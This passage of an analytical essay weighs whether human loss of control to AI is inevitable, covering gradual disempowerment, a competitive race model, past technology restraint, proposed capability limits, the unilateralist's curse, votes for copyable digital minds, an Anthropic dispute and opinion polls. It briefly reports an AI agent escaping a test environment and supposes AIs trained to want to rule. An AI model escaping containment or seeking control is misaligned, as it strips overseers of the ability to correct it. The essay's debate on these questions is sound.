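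These systems may fail to correct one another. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that grow rich from AI can also pay for lobbying and advertising to protect their position, which makes them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this.

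People would presumably object at some point, and this is the focus of Jedlička's sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He complains that in such scenarios feedback only ever makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, people who feel threatened organise. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

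That is a good reason to doubt that the drift will be smooth, but it doesn't show that opposition would stop it. Strikes work because employers need workers, and the argument concerns a future in which they no longer do. Opposition is therefore much more likely to succeed early, when people may see the least reason for it.

Ball offers some evidence for optimism. He told a Harvard audience that someone who heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today would have expected far more joblessness than there is (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). This counts against people who expected rapid displacement. It counts much less against Kulveit and colleagues, because in their simple model a healthy job market isn't a sign that people are safe. Wages in the model rise at first, because people still have to do the remaining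 tasks, and collapse shortly before AI can do everything.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* suggests that civilisation may have stopped organising itself around human flourishing before AI arrived. If so, people have already lost some of their influence and have more reason to protect the rest.

Barnett accepts most of the forecast but denies that it is bad. He thinks humanity will probably lose power even if AI develops gradually and governments regulate it strictly. He compares humanity to the aristocrats of the 18th century, who might have kept their power for a few more decades by blocking the industrial revolution. But many of them gained from industry as individuals. Some became industrialists, and over time they came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's dominance. Barnett thinks humans could similarly share control with AIs, come to see them as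 people, and perhaps upload themselves and join them.

The comparison with aristocrats explains well how a class can lose its power through drift, as each member does something sensible. It is weaker as reassurance. British aristocrats gave up power slowly, kept much of their land, and lived under laws made by people who needed the same food and air as they did. French and Russian aristocrats lost power faster, and many were executed or driven into exile. The security that the losers keep is therefore what matters, and drift would tend to remove it.

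### The competitive trap

Most of these arguments rely on competition, which can make people do something that none of them wants. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, can each hold back or push ahead. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A pushes ahead | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

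If company B holds back, company A gets a payoff of 10 by pushing ahead and only 8 by holding back. If B pushes ahead, A gets 3 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each company does better by pushing ahead whatever the other does. They both push ahead and get 3, although they would both have got 8 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither company is greedy or stupid.

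Enforcement can change the result. If pushing ahead brings a penalty of more than 3, each company does better by holding back, whatever the other does. A penalty between 2 and 3 gives each company a reason to keep holding back as long as the other does, but once both are pushing ahead, neither has a reason to stop first. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than 12 for holding back to be better in both cases.

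A change in beliefs can also alter the game. In the table, whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. Suppose instead that it has a chance *t* of escaping control, an outcome worth 0 to everyone. Winning the race is then worth 10 × (1 − *t*), and a tie is worth 3 × (1 − *t*). Once *t* is above 20%, winning is worth less than the 8 that each company gets if both hold back. But a company that holds back alone still gets 0, so it also needs some confidence that its rival will hold back too.

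| Chance that the winner loses control | How sure a company must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | Never sure enough |
| 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 4% |

So a company that thinks the danger is 50% should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. This makes belief in inevitability partly self-fulfilling. If each company is certain that the other will push ahead, both will, even if both think the project will probably be a disaster. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to.

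The real situation is harder because there are more than two companies. If there are ten and each is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is only about 35%. Organisations also change once they are in the race. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thinks organisations end up speeding up AI's arrival, whatever their original goal was.

But companies do sometimes hold back alone. In September, after one of its agents escaped from a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says hurt it competitively (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic reportedly postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). These pauses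 were short enough that a company could hope to catch up afterward, and nobody has shown that a company would voluntarily drop out of the race.

### Technologies that people have held back

People who think refusal is possible often mention human reproductive cloning. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and in 2018 scientists in China announced that they had cloned monkeys, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human baby. Dozens of countries ban the practice, and most scientists are unwilling to attempt it.

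Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but they don't think it shows much. They argue that even if cloning worked perfectly, a country that cloned its best physicists would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up. They also point out that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation. This seems right but incomplete. Cloning was also dangerous and inefficient (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts), and most couples who want a baby have other ways to have one, so nobody had to give up much by forgoing it.

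Other cases fit better in some ways and worse in others.

| Technology | How well restraint worked | An important difference from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No confirmed births | It offers nobody a quick advantage |
| Gases that destroy the ozone layer | Countries phased out nearly all of them | Companies had affordable substitutes |
| Biological weapons | Most countries gave them up, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a huge programme | They are hard to use without endangering one's own side |
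| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them, and many others could have built them | A country can build a bomb without undoing everyone else's restraint |

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for anyone who hopes to refuse AI, and Barnett and colleagues treat them as the true test. They offer an enormous advantage and have no substitute. Several countries built them, but far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. Sweden gave up its programme, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. So countries can turn down even a decisive weapon, at least when they have allies to protect them or expect their neighbours to turn it down too.

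Restraint on AI would have to be nearly universal, though. Having nine nuclear powers is far better than having 25, but limiting superintelligence to nine companies instead of 25 may not help if any one of the systems could take over. Human gene editing shows how difficult universal restraint is. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, which nearly everyone in his profession opposed. He was sent to prison, but only after the girls had been born.

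AI is easier to restrain than cloning in one respect. A rogue cloner needs only a small laboratory, while training the most advanced models takes huge data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors can find a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Such inspections would become less useful as better chips and algorithms let people train comparable models with less computing power, so an agreement would have to become stricter over time.

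No agreement is likely to last forever. If the chance of a breakdown is 2% a year, an agreement has an even chance of lasting 34 years. That would give AI safety researchers most of a career to work on the problem, and it would let people make a much better-informed choice at the end. Someone who thinks AI dominance is inevitable may still say that an eventual breakdown proves the point, but whether people can refuse the transition or only delay it matters less in practice than it seems to.

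### Limits on how far AI can exceed people

*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from Ball's Harvard lecture, presents his own views, not OpenAI's. In the lecture, he said that people in the AI industry largely accept that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. In his view, they share only a feeling that this is inevitable, not a belief that it is good. Ball said that he despises this consensus and that people can choose to use AI to expand their abilities.

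He also said what would prove him wrong. If companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete companies run by humans, many of the basic principles of liberalism might have to go. This is an unusually useful admission from someone in his position, because people can watch for it to happen. But it also means his optimism depends on this not happening, and Hendrycks and Mechanize expect that it will.

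On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Ball's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives the wish to empower people both as the reason to keep building AI and as the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. Constantin describes the two main principles:

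- Limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people can rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.
- A company that wants to pass each threshold must first show that it has sufficient safeguards.

Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which is a way out of the trap in the payoff table. They also give a reason to limit even well-behaved AI, warning that a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This matches the worry that people with AI advisers may rule only in name.

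One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. The measure is simple, but it could miss a lot. A company might give a model better tools or have a thousand copies work together, which could greatly increase what the system can do without changing the model's perplexity.

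The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In the payoff table, the penalty for pushing ahead is still zero. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment that borrows OpenAI's title, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

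That criticism is too harsh if the companies later fill in the details, since agreements often start with principles. But the phrase "relative to people" leaves a loophole. If people count as more capable because they have AI assistants, every improvement in AI raises the limit on AI. To avoid this, the companies would have to measure how well people can understand and check things without an AI's help, and that ability may hardly rise.

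Mowshowitz sees no good alternative to a handover except not building superintelligence. He summarises the companies' approach as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most of their leaders know that people don't want a handover, but have nothing better to offer and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will think of something.

Mowshowitz's dilemma also applies to the OpenAI proposal. If the limits stay low enough for people to understand what the AI is doing, the companies have in effect agreed not to build superintelligence, at least for now. If the limits rise beyond that point, people have to control something much smarter than they are, which Mowshowitz thinks they can't do for long. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. If they mean it, they disagree with him largely about whether any safeguard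 could be good enough.

He may be too pessimistic about the middle ground. There could be a long period in which AI is extremely useful and people can still check its work, especially in fields such as mathematics, where checking a result is easier than discovering it. But companies would have to stop somewhere in that period, and they would face the same competitive pressure to go a little further at every step.

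### Does the belief spread because it is comforting?

Many people in AI feel that human control is ending, and this may reflect something they know. Jan Kulveit has suggested that a related belief, that succession would be good, may spread partly because it makes people feel better. It is painful to think that one's work might end humanity's time in charge, and less so if one sees AIs as our worthy heirs.

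Kulveit is harsher about the Mechanize essay in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, calling it an example of how clever people who do evil things find clever reasons to see themselves as heroes. Drago similarly thinks that a belief in predestined technology lets people avoid blame for speeding it up. The essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago points out that an inevitable revolution shouldn't need Mechanize to find recruits. Mechanize could consistently answer that it is hiring to bring the benefits sooner.

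Explaining a belief by the believer's motives can't show that the belief is false. A man may believe in his wife's love because he couldn't bear to doubt it, and still be right. If Barnett and colleagues are wrong about technology, it is because of cases like Sweden's bomb programme, not because of their motives.

If AI researchers believe in inevitability partly because it comforts them, the belief's popularity is weaker evidence that it is true, though the arguments for it are as strong as before. Suppose that researchers would come to believe in inevitability 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Someone who starts out 50% confident in inevitability should become about 86% confident after meeting a researcher who believes in it. But if researchers find the belief so comforting that they would hold it 50% of the time even if it were false, the same meeting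 should raise that person's confidence only to about 55%.

Kulveit's suggestion also applies to people who believe that humans are irreplaceable, or that governments will agree on a treaty in time, since those beliefs are comforting too. But inevitability doesn't comfort everyone. The AI developer who told Teslo that nobody can now stop superintelligence also said his greatest fear was that everyone might die. His belief may relieve his guilt, but he is plainly still afraid. Mowshowitz reports another remark by Teslo, that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. They don't seem to find this comforting, and they sound like players in the payoff table who would welcome a penalty.

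### What people owe to a future they can't prevent

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", a principle they associate with Kant. It means that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. If nothing anyone does could prevent an AI-dominated future, nobody has a duty to prevent it.

If people can't prevent AI dominance, they have no duty to prevent it, but very little else follows. A doctor who can't save a patient must still relieve his pain, and she mustn't hasten his death to inherit his money. People could likewise still have a duty to influence which AIs take over, what those AIs care about and what protection humans keep. They could also have a duty to delay the transition, since even Barnett and colleagues accept that bans can cause delay. Barnett and colleagues think delay would be wrong because automation will bring medical cures and enormous wealth. They may be right,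 but that is a separate argument, and their essay barely develops it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who largely agrees that technology determines how societies turn out, criticizes them for spending only a paragraph and a half on it.

To fulfil a duty to shape the transition, people also have to notice it. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track things like the share of big corporate decisions that AI makes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that Mowshowitz cites, wants governments to get reports on how far companies have automated their own AI development. Neither measure would stop the drift, but without them people might find out about it only after they had lost the means to respond.

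Inability also doesn't excuse people who brought it on themselves. A man who gambles away the rent can't pay his landlord, but he is still to blame for not paying. Similarly, if AI companies race until no government can stop them, they can't later use that as a defense.

The hardest cases involve people who could prevent something together but not alone. Suppose a child is trapped under a car that ten bystanders could lift together. Each of them can truthfully say, "I can't lift it." If nine have walked away, the tenth has no duty to try lifting it alone, though he should probably run after the others. But the ten can't excuse themselves as a group by saying the car was too heavy.

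An engineer at an AI company is in a similar position. If she resigns, somebody else will probably do her job, so she can't stop superintelligence by herself. That excuse is weaker for her than for most people because, as Drago points out, very few people can advance frontier AI, and companies have offered fortunes to hire one of them. Instead of resigning alone, she could say publicly that she would support a binding limit, or promise to stop if enough of her colleagues and competitors did. She would lose little by making such a promise if nobody else did, and it would give the others some of the confidence they need to hold back.

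## Who would have the right to decide?

Even if AI companies agreed to hold back, they would still be deciding how much danger everyone else must live with. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, accuses Anthropic's chief executive of a "nonconsensual choice to gamble with all of our lives", a complaint that applies equally to his rivals.

People often impose risks on each other without asking. A driver doesn't get permission from every pedestrian on her route, and nobody could drive if a single refusal were enough to stop them. But most of the people she endangers also drive, or at least eat food that came by lorry, and they can vote for a lower speed limit. The risk is also small. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly one in 8,500. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance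 of human extinction above 10%, a risk that an American would take about 850 years to run by using the roads.

Developers might answer that people would agree to the risk if they understood what AI could do for them. A surgeon can use that reasoning to justify operating on an unconscious stranger, but not on a conscious patient who refuses, even if she is right that he needs the operation. The people AI puts at risk are like the conscious patient in that someone can ask them whether they agree.

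Unanimous consent is impossible, though, because among eight billion people someone will always say no. The usual alternative is to give people a say instead of a veto. Many democratic theorists hold the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under this principle, a town shouldn't decide alone whether to empty its sewers into a river that the next town drinks from. Everyone on Earth would have a say in a handover to AI. A vote in Congress wouldn't be enough, because only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States.

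### People and machines that don't exist yet

A handover might affect the unborn most of all, but they can't vote, and which of them will ever exist depends on the decision. In the earlier example with ten living people, keeping control leads to 20 more humans, and replacement leads to 200 digital minds. Suppose each possible future being had a proxy who voted for the option in which that being would exist. Replacement would get 200 votes, and keeping control would get at most 30, even if all ten living people voted for it. A plan for 2,000 digital minds would win by more, so under this rule anyone could win a vote by promising to create enough beings.

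If only the ten living people vote, they may leave a poisoned planet to whoever comes next. A compromise is to let living people decide but restrict what they may do to their successors. Wales, for example, has a commissioner who speaks up for future generations when public bodies make plans. This works for clean rivers, since nearly anyone who might live in Wales will want them. It works much less well for a handover to AI, because the decision affects who the successors will be. Future humans would probably be glad that people had kept control, while happy digital minds would be glad of the handover.

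Giving AIs a say would raise a separate problem, because developers influence what AIs want. A company could train a model to want to run the world and then present that preference as a vote for the transition.

Living people can avoid guessing what later generations will want by leaving them able to choose. John Stuart Mill argued that a man who sells himself into slavery uses his freedom to end it, so respect for freedom can't be a reason to let him. An electorate that voted for an irreversible handover to AI would end its grandchildren's freedom as well as its own. By this argument, no majority has the right to approve a handover that later majorities couldn't undo.

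### One developer is enough

In practice, a single company might go ahead without any vote. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, showed that this is dangerous even if every company cares only about the common good. When several agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. Whoever acts tends to be the agent that most underestimates the harm. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the example of rabbits in Australia. Any number of settlers could have released some, and the harm happened even though most of them didn't.

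Suppose ten developers are considering a handover that is unsafe, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one proceeds. That rises to about 88% with 20 developers, or with ten developers who each make a fresh judgement twice.

Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one developer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and may rely on the same safety tests. If half of each developer's 10% chance of error comes from a flaw in a shared test, which causes either all of them or none of them to err, the chance that somebody proceeds is about 45%. If the shared flaw is the only source of error, the chance is 10%.

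Bostrom and colleagues propose countering the unilateralist's curse with a principle of conformity, which would discourage agents from acting alone. One way to apply it is to let a handover proceed only if more than half of the developers think it safe. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make this majority rule less reliable, because most developers could make the same mistake.

| Where the ten developers' errors come from | Chance that at least one wrongly approves | Chance that a majority wrongly approves |
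|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes | 65% | 0.015% |
| Half from a shared flaw, half separate | 45% | 5% |
| A shared flaw only | 10% | 10% |

A majority rule nearly eliminates the danger of a mistaken decision if the companies' errors are independent, but if ten companies trust the same faulty test, approval from all ten is no more reliable than approval from one.

Requiring all ten to agree would be safer still but would also block good handovers. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a *safe* handover unsafe, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them vetoes it. Because waiting is usually easier to undo than a handover, it makes sense to require more than a bare majority, though perhaps not unanimity.

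A careful developer could also correct for the curse without voting. Suppose a handover has a 50% chance of being safe, and each developer judges correctly 90% of the time. A developer that judges the handover safe should be 90% confident that it is. If it then learns that two equally competent rivals have independently judged the handover unsafe, its confidence should fall to 10%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that the curse doesn't afflict every kind of agent. But a company may not know what its rivals have concluded, and probably doesn't regard them as equally competent. Companies in a race also aren't purely altruistic like the agents in the model, and the profit from going first makes them readier to believe that a handover is safe.

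*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting alone. Many good things have started with someone who ignored the general opinion. In 1984 the doctor Barry Marshall drank a broth of bacteria to show that they inflame the stomach, which most specialists doubted, and he later shared a Nobel Prize. But he was risking his own health, whereas someone who acted alone to bring about an AI-dominated future would put other people at risk too.

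### Votes for minds that people can copy

If the all-affected principle applies to digital minds, they will have a claim to vote as soon as they have interests. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, warns that they could soon make up nearly the whole population because they are so easy to copy. In a world of eight billion humans and eight trillion digital minds, a human-only electorate would exclude 99.9% of the population, a larger share than apartheid South Africa excluded.

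*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* argues that if humans don't deserve greater political rights just for being human, it is unclear how they could avoid a duty to transfer a great deal of power to the digital minds they create, even though this could be very bad for humans.

The main objection is that anyone who can copy minds can manufacture votes. A company that started with one loyal mind and doubled the number every day would have 268 million after four weeks, more than the number of eligible voters in the United States. Landowners did something similar in 18th-century Britain, where a man needed property to vote in a county election. They divided their estates on paper to create extra voters who would do as they were told. The objection applies even if each copy has a good claim to a vote, because the company would still have stolen the election by creating them.

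Copying also undermines one of the reasons for holding elections. A large electorate can be wiser than a small one because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A million copies of one mind would mostly make the same mistakes, so fewer would cancel out.

One solution is to give each person a single vote at birth, which any copies have to share. If a woman uploads herself and becomes a thousand people, each of them gets a thousandth of a vote, so nobody can win an election by copying themselves. But copies that have lived apart for 30 years might be as different as sisters, and it seems harsh to give them so small a vote because they began as copies. A company could also train new minds from scratch, so the state would still have to decide which of those get a vote.

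A legislature could instead have one chamber for humans and another for digital minds, and pass laws only when both agree. The US Senate already gives Wyoming as many seats as California, which has more than 60 times as many people. With two chambers, digital minds couldn't outvote humans, however many there were. But humans could block a law against tormenting digital minds, and the company with the most copies of its digital minds could still control the digital chamber.

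The most cautious option is to give digital minds rights without equal votes. Children can't vote, but it is still a crime to hurt them, and they can own property. A digital mind might likewise have a right not to be deleted or tormented, and a human guardian could sue on its behalf. Manufacturing a million minds with these rights wouldn't let a company write anybody else's laws. (A right to an income would bring the problem back, since the company could then manufacture claims on the budget.)

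But children get the vote when they grow up, and foreigners who can't vote can often go home. Digital minds that never got a vote and had nowhere else to go would depend on human goodwill for as long as they lived. People worry about the same kind of dependence in a comfortable life under AI rule, so they can hardly dismiss it when digital minds are the ones who depend on humans.

The state could give digital minds other rights at once but withhold the vote until it had found a way to stop their owners from controlling how they vote. This would be difficult. The secret ballot protected tenants by hiding their votes from their landlords, but it wouldn't protect a mind whose owner could inspect its thoughts or retrain it before an election. Until somebody solves this problem, people have a good reason not to create minds with a strong claim to vote.

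### The dispute about Anthropic

On 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported on opinion inside Anthropic in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. People familiar with internal discussions told the news site Axios that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should do so safely instead of fighting to stay in control. According to Mills, Amodei and others think it would be irrational, and perhaps unethical, for people to keep control once AI has proved better than any human at curing diseases or preventing disasters. She also cited an old company slide that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

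An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often called publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to the article, Amodei in February favoured turning decisions over to AI where people's lives or safety depend on them. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

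Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which may be efficient but isn't worth the loss of self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it do a particular task from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its report.

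The report and the denial are mostly compatible, because Mills described a view among some employees, and Amodei can't refute that by stating his own. Amodei's distinction also explains the remark about life-critical cases, since a car that brakes by itself isn't governing anyone. The distinction fits less well with another passage Mills cites, from an essay Amodei wrote in 2024. There he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented this as one possible future and said the distribution could derive from human values.

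In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that Amodei's writing makes it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover, despite his denial. Williams also says that other Anthropic leaders have supported one much more explicitly, and that the view is mainstream in effective altruism, which has particular influence at Anthropic. The view's popularity in effective altruism is weak evidence of what one man believes. The other leaders' statements matter more, though they are better evidence of what the company might do than of what Amodei believes.

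Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. He also thinks the views Axios attributed to "top AI executives" are largely a line that OpenAI often promotes. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, so Amodei had a commercial reason to deny the story and his rivals had a commercial reason to spread it.

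Amodei's private beliefs may matter less than what he means by legitimate democratic processes. Lovely argues that any such process would start by deciding whether to build this kind of AI at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone. Anthropic and a nonprofit once had about 1,000 Americans help revise the document that sets out Claude's values. In Lovely's view, this let people say how they would adjust the AI but not whether they wanted it.

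Timing is also a problem. In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's values, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. In September he told CBS that joint oversight by several elected governments might be the right direction, and that it would be "the work of years". Yet Amodei has also written, as Lovely points out, that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, the AI could arrive before the oversight does. Amodei has also called for a way to slow AI progress deliberately, which would help. He worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He is surely right, but that is a reason to set up joint oversight before powerful AI arrives.

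The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) raises a more practical doubt, which is that a company can sincerely oppose a handover and still drift towards one. Amodei said that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, but he didn't say where the line should be. According to Anthropic's filing for its share sale, Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

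### What the public wants

Lovely says that nobody voted for any of this and that nobody would. Surveys mostly support that prediction, at least for Americans. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% wanted no superhuman AI ever, or none until it was proved safe and controllable.

Three surveys from late 2026 asked more about control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports one by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Teslo reports the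 third, by Blue Rose Research, which asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success.

| Survey | Sample | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters | 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI; 61% think humans would keep little or no control over it |
| AP-NORC | US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast; about 80% call it extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control |
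| Blue Rose Research | Just over 2,000 adults | 68% want humans to make all major decisions; 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI; 72% oppose legal rights for AI |

The wording of a poll question matters a good deal. In the Blue Rose survey, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. A button suggests that AI could be stopped instantly and without drawbacks, which would not be true of an actual ban. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which the share who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%.

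Still, no plausible rewording of the questions would turn these answers into consent. Developers can't claim that the public has tacitly agreed to a handover, or would agree if asked, when about two-thirds of people say that humans should make all the major decisions. The Blue Rose results also suggest that better safety research wouldn't be enough to change people's minds, because many dislike the future they would get if everything went well.

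The surveys can't show whether a handover would be safe or good, because respondents who have thought about superintelligence for only a few minutes may be wrong about both. The surveys also leave out the other 96% of the world's population, some of whom might accept much more risk for a cure or a decent income.

Opinion might also change, but a majority in favour of a handover would be a weaker reason to go ahead than the present majority against is to hold back. If 60% of the world approved of a handover that might kill everyone, the other 3.2 billion people would still face a risk they hadn't accepted. A majority may set speed limits, but few people think it may force a serious risk of death on the minority.

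The fact that 72% oppose legal rights for AI is also poor evidence that no AI could deserve them, because AIs weren't asked. In 1959, Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections. They reversed that decision in 1971, but women had deserved the vote all along.

Citizens' assemblies are a better way to consult the public than telephone polls. In 2016 Ireland set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, who spent several weekends hearing evidence about abortion and then recommended changing the constitution. Two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Governments could hold similar assemblies on whether to build superintelligence, and on what terms. The organisers would need to find enough experts who don't work for AI companies, and they would probably have to ask members not to rely on chatbots to form their opinions.
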